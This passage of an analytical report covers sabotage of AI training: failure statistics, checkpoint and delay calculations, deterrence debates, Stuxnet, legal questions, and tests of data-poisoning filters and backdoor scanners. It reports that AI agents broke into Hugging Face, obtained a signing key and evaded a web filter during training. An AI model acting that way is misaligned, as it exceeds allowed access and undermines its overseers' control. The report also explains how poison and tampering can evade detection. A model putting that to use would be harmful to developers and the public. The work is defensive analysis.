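| Pretraining at one site | Internal networks | Nothing directly |
| Training across several buildings | Private links between them | Stop a conventional run if the attacker cuts these links |
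| Reinforcement learning on live websites | Internet | Make tasks fail until the connection returns |
| Remote control by staff | Often the internet | Leave the run going, but with nobody able to repair the next fault |

### What ordinary failures cost

Training clusters fail so often that engineers plan for it. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of pretraining the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. Hardware faults caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Automatic recovery still kept the run doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

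Salpekar and colleagues report a better figure from later Meta records, 95–97% for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faulty memory on the chips was the most common cause of interruptions, at 22.9%, while network switches and cables caused only 5.3%.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its duration on productive training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in that period, or one every three to four minutes. A job that lost only 3% of its time cannot have stopped that often, so the count probably includes other jobs or faults that did not interrupt training.

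A smaller cluster did much worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 77.0% for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 chips, which recovered from interruptions 103 times. The figure counts only time spent on steps that the developers kept, so repeated work lowers it. The median wait before training resumed was 9.7 minutes. If that was typical, the waits took about 17 hours in total, or 3% of the run. Most of the lost time therefore had other causes, such as discarded steps and operational problems. Over the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had made fixes, the figure rose to 92.3%.

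| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | No clear count for this run | 97% |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 77.0% |

Lablup studied 12 series of automatic restarts, 73 attempts in all, and only a third of the series ended with the job running again. Manual recovery succeeded less often, at 12.5%. Each new attempt began only about 11 minutes after the last, but the median downtime was still 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without.

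Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. If a network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them will lose one about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such clusters, cites an estimate of this kind for network links alone.

### How to calculate the time lost

A run that fails must return to its last checkpoint and repeat the work since then. Failures come at random moments, so on average the run loses half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time it takes to restart:

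Share of time lost ≈ (C/2 + R) / M

C is the checkpoint interval, R is the restart time and M is the average time between failures. With checkpoints every 10 minutes, 10-minute restarts and a failure every three hours, the loss is (5 + 10) / 180, or about 8% of training time. This is consistent with the Llama 3 record. The formula leaves out the time the chips spend saving checkpoints, and it becomes unreliable when the time between failures is almost as short as the restart time.

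Salpekar and colleagues make a similar calculation for about 100,000 chips. They put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at 10, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. This figure excludes the work lost since the last checkpoint and depends heavily on the failure rate. At the 32,000-chip job's rate, and with eight chips per server, a 100,000-chip cluster would fail about every 50 minutes and lose only 20% of its time to restarts.

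Their solution lets the other groups of chips continue while the group with the fault restarts. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the delay to 3 minutes, which they calculate would raise the useful share to 80%. The same design might let a run continue, though more slowly, after losing a whole building.

### What an attacker could add

For a single attack, the time lost is A + R, where A is the age of the newest checkpoint that still works and R is the time until the cluster can train again. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical 50-day run that an attacker hits on day 40, with an assumed repair time of 30 days.

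| Attack | Work to repeat (A) | Wait (R) | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash one server | 5 minutes on average | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Crash one server and erase the last day's checkpoints | 1 day | 10 minutes | About 1 day |
| Crash one server and erase every checkpoint | 40 days | 10 minutes | About 40 days |
| Wreck the power or cooling, with checkpoints safe elsewhere | 5 minutes | 30 days | About 30 days |
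| Wreck the power or cooling and erase every checkpoint | 40 days | 30 days | About 70 days |

A state trying to slow a rival by sabotage would therefore gain far more from erasing checkpoints or wrecking power equipment than from crashing servers. Sensible developers keep backups that make checkpoints harder to erase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, advises saving a checkpoint to the cluster's own disks every 5 to 10 minutes and copying it to separate storage. The copy helps only if an intruder on the cluster cannot delete it. If power or cooling equipment were wrecked, the developer could shorten the delay by moving the run to another cluster, but one with tens of thousands of suitable chips may be hard to find at short notice.

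Ordinary faults are a poor guide to deliberate attacks because their timing is unrelated to the developer's schedule. Suppose a run with 10-minute checkpoints and 10-minute restarts fails at random about every 20 minutes. By the formula, it loses 75% of its time but still makes some progress. An attacker who crashed it nine minutes after each restart finished would cause failures at nearly the same rate, but the run would make no progress because it would never reach another checkpoint.

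Hardware faults also tend to recur in the same machines, which engineers can remove. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. An intruder who controlled the management software could attack a different server each time and use up the cluster's three spares.

Diagnostic tools have the same limitation. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a program that finds the faulty server, and it identified the right one in 97.8% of cases. The program relies on records that the servers supply, and an intruder, unlike a broken memory chip, might falsify them.

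### Cut cables and damaged data centres

Jain (2026), who works for Tata Communications, a company that sells capacity on submarine cables, writes in *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day* that such cables carry more than 99% of international data. But many routes have more than one cable, so a single cut tends to slow traffic rather than stop it. After several cables in the Red Sea were damaged in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted traffic and warned customers of its Azure cloud service that traffic through the Middle East might be slower. Tanner reports in *Pakistan’s internet back to normal after yet another fault on SEA-ME-WE 5* that Pakistan regained full service on that cable a day after a fault. Such delays would hold up data transfers, but a training run already under way at one site could continue.

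*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not cyberattacks. Microsoft's worst outage, in November, lasted more than 24 hours and affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others. Microsoft traced it to a network upgrade and a hidden bug. In February, a cleanup program at the internet company Cloudflare misread an empty value as an instruction to remove every customer address route on its list. The program withdrew about 1,100 routes before engineers stopped it, and the outage lasted six hours.

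A power cable fault can do more harm than a data cable fault. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's London data centres. The control system that should have switched the supply had a configuration error, and services were disrupted for about six hours.

Physical attacks have done much more lasting damage. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Drone activity disrupted AWS in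 the region again weeks later.

Six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to fail independently, so that customers can keep a copy of their data in each. In Bahrain the damage spanned several zones. AWS said this exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer who followed the usual advice for guarding against accidents and kept copies in every Bahrain zone, but none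 abroad, could still have lost all their data.

None of these reports mentions an interrupted training run, but they are the best evidence on how long repairs to a bombed site can take. Based on them, the 30-day repair in the table looks optimistic for damage on that scale.

### When a developer stops its own training

Security concerns interrupted OpenAI's training in 2026 for much longer than a typical hardware fault would have. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says that the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The company was also cautious because of early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability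 under OpenAI's safety rules.

A second pause began in September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but on September 20 it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing on the system.

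OpenAI's first pause alone lasted two weeks, while all 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training together took up less than 10% of a 54-day period, or under five and a half days. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training in August and may have used idle chips for other work, but the company wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimates that its ongoing, expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

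No outside attacker caused these pauses, but an attacker might try to cause another pause. Under the August rules, when OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An intruder who could trigger convincing alerts might stop a run without damaging anything. This would be hard to repeat, since each alert would prompt an investigation that might expose the intruder.

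### Errors that do not stop the run

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and training continues with that number. Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from this and other numerical faults in their 32,000-chip job. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped above 10 million.

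Smaller errors are harder to see. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that a model's loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, can look much the same while its weights drift from the correct values. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults could also cause brief jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the parameters. They propose detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one is found, which worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

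The harm depends partly on where the error falls. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into two small models during training. While the model was making predictions, errors did lasting harm if they fell in the calculation of how strongly words influence one another. While the software was working out how to adjust the model's weights, the size of the numbers mattered more than where the error fell. Checks based on these findings kept training close to normal but slowed it by 1.65% to 6.76%.

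These researchers studied the kinds of errors caused by failing hardware, but an intruder who controlled a server could choose which numbers to change and by how much. ByteDance's system, for example, looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the overall size of the weight updates, so an intruder could try to make changes too small to cause one. It is unclear whether such small changes could do serious damage, because later training might correct them. Meta also has servers repeat identical training steps and compares the results, which should expose a chip that miscalculates. But malicious software might avoid detection by calculating correctly whenever it recognised the test.

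An attacker could also slow a run without corrupting anything. Chips that work in step must wait for the slowest, and a slow machine often reports no error. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs were affected by slow machines and finished about 35% late on average. That is a much greater loss than the 8% in the checkpoint example. Engineers could easily mistake a deliberate slowdown for an ordinary one.

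Checkpoints saved after an error contain it, just as backups of an altered dataset do. The textbook advises keeping only the last three checkpoints. At 10-minute intervals, the oldest of the three is never more than half an hour old, so engineers who noticed an error an hour late would have no clean copy. Developers therefore also need to keep some much older checkpoints.

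## Strategic analyses of whether a state could delay a rival's AI by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects and think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still strike back. The debate rests mostly on argument because no state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run.

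### The argument for mutual sabotage

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would disable the project before it succeeded.

A state could delay a rival's AI in steps, beginning with espionage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the later steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. If every government expects this response, none is likely to try to build superintelligence alone.

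The proposed trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory as both a prediction and a policy. They think states will be tempted to sabotage such projects whatever anyone recommends, and that agreed warning steps, inspections and talks would make this less dangerous.

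The prediction holds only if a rival can detect the project in time, reach it, delay it long enough to matter, and do so without starting a war worse than the threat.

### Seeing and reaching the project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They think AI clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, visible attacks, known attackers and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after being hit, whether its retaliation would work, and whether it could keep control of the technology. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could also advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

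MIRI adds that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and that a model can improve a lot after training. A foreign spy would know less than the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

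Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors would be a recognisable red line, and that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, citing the US power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke retaliation. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The projections are also only forecasts. A foreign government could easily misjudge a project from outside, since OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in 2026.

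There is better evidence that an attacker could reach an AI project. The 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Fireworks show that determined intruders can get deep into companies that build or host AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain.

However, disrupting one project is much easier than disrupting a whole country's AI industry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made earlier with two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move training to another site or spread it across several. A break-in at one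 company is therefore good evidence that a state could cause a short disruption, but not that it could deny its rival advanced AI altogether.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran's enrichment

The best-known attempt to delay a strategic technology by cyberattack is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by February 2010.

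That comes to about 11.5% of the machines. If they would otherwise have run for a year at the average rate, Iran lost about six weeks of the plant's output. This estimate is rough because not every installed centrifuge was running. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, reported that Iran had also turned off many centrifuges that the malware had not destroyed.

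The link between Stuxnet and the 1,000 machines is an inference. Albright, Brannan and Walrond reasoned in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that Iran had replaced the machines because they broke. Centrifuges of that model often broke anyway, but Iran lost more than the analysts expected. Two months later, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the three analysts called the effect "significant" but noted that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium.

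Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, was more sceptical. She judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded that Stuxnet had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The stockpile's growth shows that losing a tenth of the machines did not stop the programme, but it doesn't prove that the attack failed, since the stockpile might have grown faster without it.

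Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes later sabotage at Natanz. An explosion and fire in 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and another explosion and a blackout followed in 2021. The history of Natanz suggests that sabotage can delay a program, but that an attacker who wants a long delay must keep attacking, even when the target is a country much poorer than the United States or China.

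### Whether AI is harder to set back

An AI project is easier to repair than a centrifuge plant in one respect, because developers can copy its data and models. Iran had to replace each broken centrifuge, but a developer can restore training data from another copy and resume from a saved checkpoint, so a crash may delay training by only minutes. MIRI says developers can also undo interference with training, even if they don't notice it immediately.

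Developers can recover from sabotage more easily when they know what the attacker changed. Banerjee and Aarne think crude tampering with a model's weights would be easy to spot, because the model's error rate would jump compared with earlier checkpoints. A backdoor might not cause such a jump. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could plant backdoors in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust those models with military work. A false claim would be easy to make, but disproving it could take a long investigation. Real or claimed backdoors may be a more promising way to cause delay than destroying data that has many copies, though Delaney offers the idea as a possibility and gives no example.

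Copies are also useless without machines to run them. Amazon still could not restore some data six months after Iranian drones hit its data centres in the Gulf, and destroyed AI chips might take months to replace. But countries are adding chips so quickly that even a very destructive attack might cause only a short delay. Suppose a country's stock of chips triples every year and is due to grow from 100 units to 300 this year. An attacker destroys 90 units at the start of the year but leaves the supply of new chips alone. The country still receives 200 new units, so it ends the year with 210. Without the attack it would have had 210 after about eight months, so the attack delays it by only about four months.

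This example assumes that the country has enough buildings and electricity for the new chips, and that investors keep paying for them. An attacker could cause a longer delay by cutting off the supply of new chips, but that would matter less once the rival had enough to finish its project. The rival could also move chips from commercial services to its leading developer, so even a long interruption in supply might slow that developer less than it slowed the rest of the industry.

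A short delay could still be valuable in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If China delayed American developers by four months and its own work continued, it would close two-thirds of that gap. If both sides sabotaged each other equally, the gap might stay the same while both slowed down. MIRI's essay reports that this often happened in tabletop exercises, where players representing the two governments used covert sabotage but never halted AI development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the players and organisers assumed sabotage could do.

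### Why delay may not deter

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to carry out the forbidden act without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened penalty must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

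The condition about costs is especially hard to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it destroyed. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let G be what a state gains if it builds superintelligence first, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and K any further cost of being attacked, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. If giving up is worth zero, then trying is worth:

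(1 − p) × G − p × K

The state is deterred from racing to build superintelligence only if K is greater than G × (1 − p) / p, where G is the value of the prize, p is the chance that sabotage works, and K is what the state loses if it does. If sabotage works half the time, K must be greater than G. If it works 90% of the time, K must be greater than a ninth of G, which is still enormous if the prize is lasting dominance over every rival. Giving up may also be worth less than zero, because the other side might then build superintelligence itself, which would raise the required K further.

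MIRI therefore expects the threat to work only if it includes punishment beyond the AI project, which carries a greater risk of escalation. It also notes that governments are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if going ahead looked worthwhile on balance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. They argue that the threat would push developers towards less alarming methods and make them spend money on protection. A rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. Their claim is weaker than the original one, that no power would dare attempt a monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently.

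The two also dismiss the problem of identifying an attacker. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. That is reasonable for the general risk of failure, but they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a government cannot act on a warning if it doesn't know who sent it. Training runs fail so often that engineers might mistake a covert attack for a hardware fault and miss the warning.

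### Attacking without starting a war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk even a cyberattack on a major American project. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be more dangerous. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack after misreading the evidence.

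Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's warning steps and inspections would reduce them. They may be right that a race is dangerous with or without a doctrine of sabotage, but they do not show that openly preparing to attack would make war less likely, and there is no comparable case to test that claim against.

Wildeford and Delaney also wrote that the world regards missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon weaken that objection, but Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were in neighbouring countries. The strikes are evidence that a state at war will attack commercial computing, but they provide little evidence about whether one nuclear power would strike another's territory in peacetime to slow its research.

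The two camps give opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to harden, disperse and conceal its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, who are also at RAND, likewise recommend making the AI industry more resilient. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if such measures made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

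Leaving projects vulnerable has a more immediate drawback. If a company weakens its defences so that a cautious foreign government can get in, criminals, other states and rogue AI agents can get in more easily too. Given how many intruders got into AI companies in 2026, this is a strong practical reason to prefer Mazarr's advice.

### What international law says about sabotaging data

The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examined whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. Their summary appears in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* from the Lieber Institute, a US military law centre at West Point. It starts with the United Nations Charter, which prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other except with consent, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

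Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Some cyber sabotage could, and many argue that Stuxnet did, but no state has made that claim. They also think that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so a rival could not justify forcible sabotage as self-defence. This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja, who write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and expect international norms to change accordingly. Corn and Jensen's view is the better guide to current law, under which a physical strike on a data centre would be much harder to defend than data poisoning.

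Sabotage that falls short of force may still break the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen give more weight to the intended result than to the damage to the data. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices might be coercion, while a carefully limited operation that only hindered its progress might not be. They find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such, just as none bans espionage, but they warn that states have set few precedents.

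By this test, MAIM may be harder to defend legally than ordinary secret sabotage. Its purpose is to make a rival government change its AI policy, and the more openly a state says so, the more its operation looks like coercion. Corn and Jensen do not discuss MAIM, so this is only an inference from their reasoning.

### Whether states want to do it yet

Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to sabotage AI given its capabilities when they wrote. They saw no urgent race between the United States and China for human-level AI, and AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. States have usually reserved sabotage for military technology, such as Iran's centrifuges, or for critical infrastructure. A state that attacked an American company would also risk diplomatic costs and retaliation, and would use up secret software flaws it might need elsewhere.

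They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons and their development. Their forecast is plausible because it follows from how states have chosen targets before, but they don't say how capable AI must become before sabotage is worth the risk. Mazarr sees little sign that the American or Chinese government thinks in these terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so a rival would have no single moment to attack.

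*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by US Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants, treats the danger as more immediate. Pleasants argues that attacks on AI infrastructure suit "gray zone" conflict (hostile acts below the threshold of war) because they are deniable, can persist unnoticed and can spread to every product built on a poisoned model. His main precedent is a 2022 attack by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit that studied the control systems of Ukraine's power grid and used them to cut electricity during a missile attack.

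Sandworm's record is strong evidence that a state will patiently learn a complex system and turn it against its owner. Pleasants claims that every element of Sandworm's method "translates directly" to AI, but this is an analogy, and he gives no case of a state sabotaging a training cluster this way. His scenario also differs from MAIM because the attacker wants to weaken a rival secretly and benefits if the damage looks like an engineering fault, whereas an attacker who wants to deter must eventually make the threat known. Quiet sabotage therefore depends on fewer of MAIM's premises, and states may be more likely to try it.

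Delaney has estimated how likely the full theory is to hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

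These probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. The 60% chance for China's attacks also covers both whether China would dare to attack and whether its attacks would work. Break-ins, bombed data centres and the record at Natanz offer some evidence on whether attacks would work. Whether China would dare, and how Washington would respond, depends on what a few leaders would believe in an unprecedented crisis.

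## Tests of filtering, provenance checks and model inspection

A developer can screen text before training, check that stored files have not changed, inspect the finished model for backdoors, and control which sources a chatbot retrieves. Most published tests cover poison filters and model scanners. These filters and scanners tend to work well on the kinds of poison their designers expected and poorly on other kinds.

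### Filters before training

Developers build quality filters to remove spam, garbled text and unwanted languages, not to find poison. Because these filters score whole pages, Graf and colleagues propose three changes aimed at planted comments. Extraction software could delete readers' comments or filter them more strictly than the article. Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat it as riskier when new comments have appeared. Graf and colleagues give no test results for these proposals. Deleting comments should stop most of the simulated attack, but it would also discard useful discussion and do nothing about sites that the attacker owns. Comparing crawls would flag every page with an active comment section.

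Other filters look for poison directly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested several on the example answers that developers use in post-training. One compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. Another asked a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor attack that relied on the odd word "BadMagick".

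The researchers then made poisoned examples that looked harmless. They told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions, and deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers included a correct conversion of 15°C to 59°F. Models trained on these answers still tended to name the target when asked for their favourites. The filters caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the judge the target and the method, and they mistakenly flagged clean examples at about the same rate.

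After training on the pro-UK data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of test answers when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the examples, 56% when the informed judge had filtered the data, and 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer. The paper calls such reductions marginal, but paraphrasing sometimes had a much larger effect. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut answers naming Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%.

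This attack would be hard for an outsider to carry out because its success depended on the poison's share of the data, unlike in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The main tests used entirely poisoned datasets. Someone who supplies a company with a complete post-training dataset could reach such a share, but someone posting web comments could not.

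*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". It suggests looking for consensus, such as trusting an image's caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would hinder an attacker who can write on only a few sites, but the Pravda network already publishes the same claims on dozens of sites.

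The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that this does little against backdoors, but it may help against false claims if the added pages cover the same subject accurately.

### What hashes and signatures can prove

Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Suppose a curator lists a web page that gives a dam's capacity as 40 million litres and publishes the page's cryptographic hash. An attacker later buys the domain and changes 40 to 400. The altered page produces a different hash, so the download program rejects it. But if the page had said 400 from the start, the hash would match and the program would accept the false figure.

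An intruder who can replace both a file and its published hash can defeat a hash check. A digital signature prevents this because only someone with the secret key can produce it. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original dataset and every revision, then verifying the database before each training run and stopping the run if the check fails. An intruder who steals the key can still sign altered data, and OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key during their 2026 intrusion.

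Hashes work best on files that should never change. Carlini and colleagues found that on web images they also reject many harmless changes. Raw web crawls have no trusted original to compare them with, as the agencies acknowledge. A developer can still hash its own copy after the crawl, which would expose an intruder's later edits but not text that was already poisoned when the crawler saved it. Similarly, a matching hash shows that a checkpoint is the file the training software saved, not that the model learned from clean data.

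The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, but such a certificate cannot cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

Hashes of stored files also miss changes made while a model is running. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes an October 2026 report in which the security firm Eclypsium warns that an attacker who controls a computer's firmware (the low-level software that operates its hardware) or other software on it could alter a model in memory. The file on disk would still match its hash. Eclypsium suggests that a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software components.

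That scenario goes well beyond what has been measured. In a separate post on an attack called GPUHammer, Eclypsium describes how researchers flipped individual bits in the memory of an Nvidia chip and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An attacker can therefore wreck a model without touching its stored file. However, ordinary testing would reveal so large a drop, and steering a model towards one chosen flaw is much harder.

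### Scanners for finished models

If poisoned data gets past these checks, someone can still search the finished model for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner first gives the model formatting markers from its chat template, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data. It then extracts suspicious strings and scores each as a possible trigger. The model's attention tends to concentrate on a real trigger regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random if the backdoor has one fixed response. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

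In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

Even a low false-positive rate would matter when few models are poisoned. If 10 of 10,000 published models had backdoors, a scanner that found 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag about 9 poisoned models and 100 clean ones.

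Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and may miss other types. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested whether sampling text from a model would reveal a less specific trigger, an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled passages had anything to do with the backdoor, so sampling could miss such a trigger. The experiment did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

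Other scanners also fail when their assumptions are wrong. BAIT looks for outputs that a model seems unusually likely to produce. In tests for *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it raised no false alarms but missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words. BEAT assumes that a trigger changes whether a model refuses a request. It failed in tests for *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) because the backdoor made the model assign wrong labels and had no effect on refusals.

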